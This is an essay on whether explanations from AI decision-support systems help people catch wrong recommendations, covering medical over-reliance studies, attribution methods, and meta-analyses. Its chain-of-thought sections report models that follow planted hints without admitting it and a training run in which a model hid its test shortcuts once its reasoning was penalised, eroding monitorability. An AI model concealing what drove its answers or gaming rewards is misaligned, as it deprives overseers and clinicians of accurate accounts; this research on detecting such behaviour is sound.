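The dispute about lactate doesn't meet the condition on information, because nothing about this one patient determines how much weight lactate should get. Predictions of reoffending have a further problem, because even someone who verified every input and weight couldn't be sure what the defendant would do.

### When people bother to check

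A reviewer who can check an answer may still decide it isn't worth the effort. Amann and colleagues note that physicians rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with a system. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

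Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 grids). It made no clear difference on a 10 × 10 grid, where people could easily find the exit themselves. The researchers had expected it to help on a 25 × 25 grid too, but found no clear effect. A written path ("left, up, right" and so on) was harder to follow and didn't reduce over-reliance at any size. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

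People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. This is consistent with how much they could gain by checking. If the system is wrong one time in five, a perfect check that leads to the right exit adds an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

By the same reasoning, a disagreement should make checking more attractive. In the earlier example, where the system is 90 percent accurate and the reviewer 80 percent, the system is wrong in 10 percent of all cases but in 31 percent of disagreements, so a check is about three times as valuable after a disagreement. The maze experiments didn't test this, because participants saw the AI's suggestion before choosing an exit.

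The mazes also made errors unusually easy to see, even without expertise, because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall. A wrong treatment recommendation, by contrast, may come with an explanation in which every statement is true, so checking the statements would not reveal the error.

### Later tests of checking

Later experiments suggest that what people can check matters a great deal. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge whether an AI system had extracted facts correctly from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30 percent of its answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation from a language model. The last column below is a rough calculation from the accuracy and acceptance figures.

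| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were right | AI answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy barely differed, because people who accept nearly everything do well when most answers are right. But people who saw the explanation missed more than half the errors. The researchers had told the language model to justify the answer it was given, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from a large controlled experiment. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation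 contradicted itself.

Written reasoning may add little for people who can already judge the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates whether a language model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the reasoning, a small difference for so few people. When other language models stood in for human judges, errors by more accurate models tended to be harder to catch. Rewording the reasoning didn't help, but adding outside information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

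A better layout can make checking easier. In Nguyen's *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 participants detected 73.5 percent of errors in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but 85.6 percent when they could explore the steps as an interactive graph. Tools for checking aren't always enough, though. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted. The chatbot's answer came first and shaped how they looked for confirmation.

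### Which disagreements an explanation can settle

A useful explanation has to match the source of the disagreement.

| Source of the disagreement | What an explanation can offer | What the reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The inputs used, or a finding she missed | The correct facts, and the skill to recognise the finding |
| Different weighing of the same evidence | The factor on which they differ | Outcomes of similar patients |
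| Different tolerance of risk | The estimated risk and the threshold for acting | A judgment about which mistake is worse |
| Different values | The outcome the system is meant to improve | The patient's wishes |

In the example of the faulty cuff, the doctor and the system end up agreeing that the patient should stay on the ward. But the 50 percent threshold gives equal weight to an unnecessary transfer and a missed one. If another doctor thinks a missed transfer is three times as bad, her threshold is 25 percent, and she will want to move the patient at a risk of 38 percent. Displaying the threshold lets her see why she and the system differ, but it doesn't settle which threshold to use.

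Amann and colleagues argue that a system built to maximise survival may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. They would like systems to offer options for different priorities, and they think patients first need to understand which variables and goals the system uses. If an explanation shows that the system's goal differs from the patient's, the doctor has a reason to set the recommendation aside, even if the prediction behind it is accurate.

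Some disagreements are about definitions. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The review found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as following the standard definition, but most versions left out urine output, its strongest indicator of how a patient will fare. A doctor who predicts kidney injury and a system that doesn't may therefore both be right if they use different definitions. An explanation that precisely defines the predicted condition would reveal this, whereas a ranking of the most important inputs might not.

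## Does the explanation report what produced the recommendation?

A marked path through a maze is useful whether or not it shows how the system found the exit. But if Dr. Parker wants to know whether PE-TER took the old bleed into account, she needs a *faithful* explanation, one that correctly describes what produced the output. Many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure generates them after the output instead of reading them off the model's own workings. They may be accurate in some respects and wrong in others.

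### How an attribution is calculated

Suppose PE-TER estimates the risk of a major bleed on the full dose from just two facts about the patient.

| | No past bleeding | Past bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| No kidney disease | 2% | 6% |
| Kidney disease | 4% | 14% |

Dr. Parker's patient has both conditions, so the estimate is 14 percent. An attribution method divides this figure between them.

LIME, a method from 2016, makes altered versions of the patient's data and runs the system on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum, in which versions more like the real patient count more. The weights in the sum are the explanation. If LIME ignores the version without either condition, because it is least like the real patient, kidney disease gets 8 points (14 − 6) and past bleeding gets 10 (14 − 4). If it counts all four versions equally, they get 5 and 7. The person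 running LIME chooses how much less the less similar versions count.

SHAP, the averaging method from the blood-pressure example, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the system's output when only the features in *S* have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. With two features, it is always one half:

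- Kidney disease: ½ (4 − 2) + ½ (14 − 6) = 5
- Past bleeding: ½ (6 − 2) + ½ (14 − 4) = 7

Added to the starting risk of 2 percent, these give 14. (With 20 features there are over a million groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.)

The calculation compares this patient with a baseline patient, who here had neither kidney disease nor past bleeding. A kidney ward might instead use a typical kidney patient who has never bled. Kidney disease would then contribute nothing and past bleeding would contribute 10 points, although neither the system nor the patient has changed.

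When features are correlated, SHAP's results also depend on how it fills in missing facts. A hypothetical version of PE-TER ignores kidney disease and estimates the risk at 10 percent for anyone with past bleeding and 2 percent for everyone else. One in five patients overall has bled before, compared with one in two kidney patients. To calculate what kidney disease alone contributes, SHAP has to fill in the missing fact about bleeding. For a patient with both conditions, using the rate for all patients gives kidney disease 0 points and past bleeding 6.4. Using the rate for kidney patients gives kidney disease 1.2 points and past bleeding 5.2. The second method therefore attributes an effect to kidney disease even though the system doesn't use it. The first method avoids this, but with more features it can create combinations that rarely occur in real people, and the system's output for those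 may mean little.

In the original table, kidney disease adds 2 points for someone who has never bled and 8 for someone who has. The average does not show this difference, as with lactate and blood pressure.

### Contradictory explanations

Explanation methods involve many choices, so they often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had run into contradictions. They objected when two methods picked out different top features or disagreed about a feature's direction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against it under another. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales.

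Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods directly. They tested a neural network trained on data about defendants that had only seven features, and 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of the responses about how to choose between them, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

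Two methods can contradict each other without either being broken. In the example above, kidney disease contributes 8, 5 or 0 points, and each figure is the correct answer to a slightly different question. But Dr. Parker would see only "kidney disease: 5" and could easily take it for the only correct measure of how much kidney disease mattered.

Agreement between methods isn't very reassuring either. Some of the pairs that agreed most consistently were closely related, such as a method that measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input and another that averages the same measurement over noisy copies of the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion for users, but the methods could still agree on an unfaithful explanation.

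Clinicians may be less troubled by all this than data scientists. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. Each looked at two cases in which a system had warned that a patient would deteriorate. For each case, two methods each listed three main factors behind the warning. In one case, only one method's list included the vital sign that had set off the alarm. In the other, both methods listed it but ranked it differently.

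The participants weren't very concerned about the contradictions, as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse would probably take any alert seriously, even one with a poor explanation, and find out what was wrong with the patient. Several preferred whichever explanation fitted their own thinking about the case.

This is a reasonable way to treat an alarm, because checking on a patient takes little effort and lets the clinician see for herself. It is harder to apply to a disputed treatment. One senior doctor in the study would trust such a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Every alert in the interviews was also correct, so the study can't show how participants would respond to contradictory explanations of a false alarm. An explanation that fits the doctor's thinking may also not reflect how the system produced its recommendation.

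### A second model's account

Boris Babic and three colleagues made a more general objection in 2021. In the kind of explainable AI they criticise, an opaque model makes the prediction and a second, simpler model imitates it. The explanation describes the second model, but a doctor who reads it may feel that she understands the first. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", and it may give her confidence that the explanation doesn't justify. They would prefer regulators to ask for evidence from clinical trials that a system is safe and works.

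The objection is a particular problem for a reviewer who disagrees with the system. Even if the imitation gave the same recommendation as PE-TER for 95 percent of patients, it could do so for different reasons, since many combinations of facts point to the same treatment. The patients on whom the two models differ are also likely to be unusual, and an experienced doctor probably disagrees with the system more often about unusual patients.

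In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that if an explanatory model matched the original completely and people could understand it, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanatory model. They conclude that a post hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

An explanation can leave out almost everything about a model and still be right about the one thing the reviewer asked. "The recommendation would be the same without the old bleed" is a single sentence about a system with perhaps millions of weights, but Dr. Parker can test it by deleting the bleed and running PE-TER again. Babic and colleagues' argument is stronger against explanations that nobody can test in this way, or that a doctor mistakes for a complete account.

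Another response is to avoid opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use *interpretable* models, which they can read directly, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that rated Glenn Rodríguez. With rules like these, he could have seen at once whether the wrong input affected his result.

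Rudin's argument is strong where the data are a table of meaningful facts. An interpretable model built on such data automatically provides a faithful explanation, but that explanation doesn't show that the model is right. The doctor in the intensive-care example could see that the system added 1.5 points for high lactate, and still thought 1.5 was too many.

Images are harder because a pixel, unlike a defendant's age, means nothing by itself. A radiologist could inspect a formula over a million pixels but would learn nothing useful from it. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so a doctor could see which patch of a mole resembles which earlier melanoma. But a neural network still measures the resemblance, and it may use the colour of the skin when the doctor assumes it used the border of the mole.

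Language is harder still, because the systems that can read a patient's notes and discuss treatment are neural networks with billions of weights, and no short list of rules does the same job. Reviewers get prose explanations from them instead.

### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a heat map made afterwards. But other things may influence the answer too, and the text may not mention them.

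To test whether a model's explanation reports what produced its answer, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

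In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which the answer switched to match the hint. The share of these cases in which the explanation acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another. Larger models didn't consistently have higher rates. The rates also varied with the type of hint and the scoring method.

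| Hint | Admitted, according to a single AI judge | Admitted, according to a keyword search backed by three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

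The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an admission. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the professor's view. A model can mention an opinion in passing, give other grounds for agreeing with it, and so pass the first test while failing the second. (The wording of the hint also matters. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues had put one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, at 39 percent. Young used blunter hints and got 74.8.)

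By a rough keyword count, the reasoning also mentioned the hint far more often than the final answer did, in about 87.5 percent of cases compared with 28.6 percent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer learns less about what influenced it than one who also reads the reasoning.

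Medical questions give similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 exam questions, and they answered 86 to 92 percent correctly without a hint. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

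Hospital records often contain such hints. A referral may already include the words "suspected embolism", or a senior colleague may have noted a preferred treatment. If Dr. Parker enters her own view and the system agrees with her, its rationale may cite the scan and the symptoms without mentioning that her opinion was the deciding factor. She would then mistake the recommendation for an independent second opinion.

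Afolabi and colleagues also redacted the stated reasoning steps one at a time and ran the models again. Only about 10 percent of the redactions changed the answer. They take this as evidence that much of the reasoning had little to do with the answer, but redacting a step from good reasoning may or may not change the answer either. If three findings each point to an embolism, removing any one of them should not change the diagnosis.

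### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to drawing strong conclusions from hint tests. Any readable account of a large network has to leave things out, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80 percent of the relevant reasoning as unfaithful, but other tests gave conflicting results for many of the same texts. For instance, when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, so it had depended at least partly on the reasoning. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

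They then had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a roughly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. The models rarely mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting or data, even across repeated attempts. Incompleteness could therefore plausibly explain why a model sometimes leaves out the professor's opinion, but it doesn't explain well why the models leave out the hidden hints.

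The distinction matters less to a reviewer than to a researcher. Dr. Parker reads one rationale, not sixteen. If it leaves out the fact that decided the recommendation, she can't use it to find out why PE-TER disagrees with her, even if everything in it is true.

### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can run into problems if they try to improve written reasoning by rewarding good reasoning and penalising bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

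Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the shortcuts didn't become rarer. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

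This run was small and wasn't part of any released model, but the same thing could happen to a medical system. If a developer penalised rationales that mention a patient's insurance, the rationales might stop mentioning it even though it still affected the recommendations. Reviewers would then find the explanations more acceptable but learn less from them.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative for other reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. They also report that Google finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than Google's earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. If a model can reach a recommendation without writing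 down its reasoning, we have less reason to assume that the reasoning it does write produced the recommendation.

### Checking a rationale as an argument

A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares clinical language models to a student who may do well in an exam by memorising that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that even complete and correct reasoning may not have produced the answer it accompanies.

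It partly helps Dr. Parker that reasoning can be correct without having caused the recommendation, because she can use the reasoning without knowing what did. Suppose PE-TER's rationale includes the claim that the patient's kidneys can cope with the drug. She can check this against the latest kidney tests. If it is true, it resolves one of her objections to the full dose, whether or not it influenced the recommendation.

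If the rationale doesn't mention the old bleed, though, Dr. Parker has to weigh the bleed herself. The omission also doesn't show that the bleed had no effect on PE-TER's recommendation, just as a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that the hint had no effect on its answer.

Finding a mistake in the rationale has a similar limit. If the kidney tests actually show poor function, that argument for the full dose fails. If the explanation were faithful, she would also know that the recommendation rested on this mistake, and could discount it. But the recommendation may have come from something else, so PE-TER's record in past disagreements still gives it some weight. She can test this by entering the correct kidney results and running the system again. If it still recommends the full dose, with a new rationale that no longer mentions the kidneys, the recommendation probably never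 depended on them.

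## Do explanations help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones?

Dr. Parker could test PE-TER's rationale by correcting an input and running the system again, but most reviewers only read an explanation before deciding. To help with disagreements, an explanation must lead people to follow more of the right recommendations without a similar increase in the wrong ones they follow.

### Switching and resisting

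Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that separate these effects. Each participant answers alone, sees the recommendation, and answers again. The measures count only cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start:

- The *switching rate* is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong, and then saw a correct recommendation, ended up right.
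- The *resisting rate* is the share of cases in which a person who began right, and then saw a wrong recommendation, stayed right.

(Schemmer and colleagues call them "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".)

In the melanoma data, the physicians had a switching rate of 55.4 percent and a resisting rate of 56.2 percent. Because the question was yes-or-no, they adopted the system's wrong answer whenever they failed to resist, which was 43.8 percent of the time. They therefore adopted the system's answer 11.6 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If they had tossed a coin in every disagreement, that gap would have been about zero.

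The switching and resisting rates need to be read together, because a physician who accepts every recommendation has a switching rate of 100 percent and a resisting rate of 0, while one who ignores the system has the reverse.

Neither measure can detect false confirmation, and both require people to give an answer before they see the recommendation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer, but a system used in a workplace may show its recommendation before the reviewer has formed a view.

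### More accurate, but no better at telling

Sixteen of those 22 experiments reported how often the final decisions were right. Hospitals care most about this figure, but it can rise even when people have become no better at spotting errors.

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time and a system does so 85 percent of the time, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases, the system alone is right in 255 and the person alone in 105. Without an explanation, she follows the system in half of their disagreements, chosen at random. With an explanation, she finds the system more convincing and follows it in 80 percent of them, again chosen at random.

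| | Switching rate | Resisting rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 70% |
| Recommendation only | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 85% |

The explanation adds 4.5 points of accuracy, although she still can't tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. When an explanation makes people follow a system more often regardless of whether it is right, the change in accuracy is

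(increase in the share of disagreements in which they follow it) × (system's accuracy − person's accuracy).

Here that is 0.3 × 0.15, or 4.5 points. If the system were only as accurate as she is, the same explanation would leave her accuracy at 70 percent, because in every 1,000 cases she would correct 63 more of her own mistakes but also adopt 63 more of the system's. If the system were less accurate than she is, the explanation would lower her accuracy.

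Real explanations can have these opposing effects. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw explanations with examples had a switching rate 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher than people who saw only the important features. But their resisting rate was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower than that of people who saw no explanation. The ranges are wide, so the sizes of both effects are uncertain. Average final accuracy would have partly hidden both effects.

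### What the averages show

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

People who saw an explained recommendation scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who saw the same kind of recommendation without an explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would beat a random person from the second about 52.5 percent of the time. The advantage over people with no support was larger, at 0.52 standard deviations, or about 64 percent of the time, but it includes the benefit of the recommendation itself.

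Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as a poor method of assigning people to groups or selective reporting. The benefit of adding an explanation was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the average.

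A few studies accounted for much of the variation. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average hardly changed (0.10), but the remaining results were much more consistent. So in most of the experiments, adding an explanation changed final accuracy only a little.

A much larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, so on average there was no synergy.

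The person in the table above would produce both results. At 82 percent, she is more accurate than she is alone (70 percent) but less accurate than the system (85 percent). She falls short of the system because she still overrides it in some disagreements and can't tell which ones it got wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues also find that gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Haag's result, because Haag compares people with and without an explanation in the same experiment, while Vaccaro and colleagues compare different experiments. For example, people's accuracy might rise from 70 to 74 percent in an experiment with a weak system that gives no explanations, and from 70 to 80 percent in another with a strong system that does. The stronger system might account for the entire difference in gains. Vaccaro and colleagues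 call this part of their analysis exploratory because features of the experiments overlap.

Both findings could still be true of explanations themselves. Haag's studies used attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, whereas a language model's explanation can include facts about the case that the person didn't know. But a larger gain over people working alone could also come from people following a good system more often. To tell these possibilities apart, we need experiments that report results for right and wrong recommendations separately.

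### Melanomas and rashes

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The system was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with participants' judgments without the system.

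| Shown with the diagnosis | System right | System wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the system was right and hurt most when it was wrong. It did best overall because the system was right five times out of six. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the written explanation would do better than the bare diagnosis with any system that was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

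The loss of 21 points looks much worse than the gain of 13, but the two figures have different starting points. Wrong advice can only do damage where the person began right, and right advice can only help where the person began wrong. The laypeople were right about 70 percent of the time on their own. If that held for both kinds of image, a gain of 13.4 points means that they switched to correct advice in about 45 percent of the cases where they could benefit, and a loss of 21.1 means that they gave in to wrong advice in about 30 percent of the cases where they could be misled. For the bare diagnosis, the figures are about 29 and 21 percent. (These are rough. The images that misled the system may also have been harder for people.)

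By this measure, the written explanations made laypeople follow the system more often whether it was right or wrong, but didn't make them worse at telling the difference, and may even have helped slightly. Other results in the study are less encouraging. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the system was right, written explanations had the clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among the explanations rated poorly. When the system was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

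The written explanations rarely described signs that weren't there. In one case, the system diagnosed a harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can be asymmetrical too. A layperson could confirm from the photograph that the mole was lopsided and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

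### Did the physicians resist?

The physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and typing in up to three diagnoses. Alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5 percent of the time. The system raised this by about 21.5 percentage points. When the system was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

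That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the physicians' initial diagnoses were correct in only 11.5 percent of cases, which left little accuracy to lose. The system was wrong in about 380 of the physicians' cases. If they were as accurate on those as on the rest, they began with the right diagnosis in only about 44. Wrong advice could have led them to abandon a correct diagnosis only in those 44 cases, which are spread over four kinds of explanation.

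The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. The system was right in about 79 percent of cases, but the physicians ranked the right diagnosis first in only about a third. The share of their three-diagnosis lists that included the right diagnosis improved much more, from 16 percent to about 60, so many physicians apparently added the system's diagnosis without ranking it first. This is a sensible way to hedge, but it means the study measured general caution as well as the ability to spot errors. Written explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate than the diagnosis alone did, but they brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a physician decide when to call a colleague.

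In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were usually right without help, which left more room for their accuracy to fall. Some received predictions from a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy fell, and heat maps that could have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce the drop.

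Xu and colleagues also gave the skin task to 320 medical students, who appeared more deferential than the physicians. The researchers classed a participant as deferential if every correct answer came on a case where the system was right, but this measure can include people who did not defer. A physician who ignored the system and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance of being wrong on both of any two cases where the system was wrong, and so might well be classed as deferential. Participants classed as deferential were less accurate on their own, and Xu, quoted in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, concludes that the people who could gain most from AI are often the easiest to lead astray. That may be true, but people with weak skills would also be classed as deferential more often by chance.

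Half of the study's conditions showed participants the system's answer before they had given their own. Seeing it first didn't change their average final accuracy. The share of deferential participants rose by about 8 percentage points among laypeople, which wasn't significant, and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. But with 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, each had about 19, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. The result fits the common worry that an early recommendation anchors reviewers' judgment, and a larger study of physicians would be worth doing.

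### Pricing used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying cars to judge whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. A language model had already assessed each car and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants saw its verdict from the start, so the experiment measures how often they accepted right verdicts and overrode wrong ones, not how often they changed their answers after seeing a verdict.

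| | Accepted a right verdict | Overrode a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points, but only because people accepted more of the right verdicts. People overrode slightly fewer of the wrong ones, though this difference could be due to chance, and the results are also consistent with a small improvement.

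Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. The most accurate group was right 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the system. They overrode the system in 30.5 percent of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

Mishra and colleagues recount that Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was correct or incorrect. Mishra and colleagues' own result is closer to that of Schemmer and colleagues, whose 200 participants switched to correct advice more often when they saw which features had mattered, but resisted wrong advice about as often with or without this information. Explanations can therefore help reviewers who would otherwise wrongly reject good advice, although this isn't the benefit people usually hope for.

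Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's verdicts on each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Showing the two partial verdicts didn't change participants' decisions when those verdicts conflicted. When they agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and lowered overriding of wrong ones from 37.5 to 25.0 percent.

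The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the overall verdict was right. All three verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake about a car's photographs and its specifications. Such agreement could mislead Dr. Parker if PE-TER reported that the scan and the patient's record both supported the full dose.

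### More persuasive reasons

If explanations work mainly by persuading people, a more persuasive one should have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a language model's prediction. Others also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each answer, they learned whether it was right.

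Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanation, which tended to exaggerate, had less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

With explanations, people followed a fairly accurate system more often without becoming more accurate. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction were noticeably more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was smaller among people who also saw an explanation. About 30 percent of participants did better than the model when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about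 23 percent of those who saw a persuasive one, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

In all three experiments with language models, written explanations made laypeople follow the system more often. Marusich and colleagues found a good deal of this increase on wrong predictions, while among the car buyers it was mostly on right verdicts. The content of the explanations may have contributed to this difference. People learned nothing new from reading that a student had never failed a class and wanted to go to university, because both facts were already on the screen. But a car buyer who overlooked worn seats in a photograph could learn about them from the explanation.

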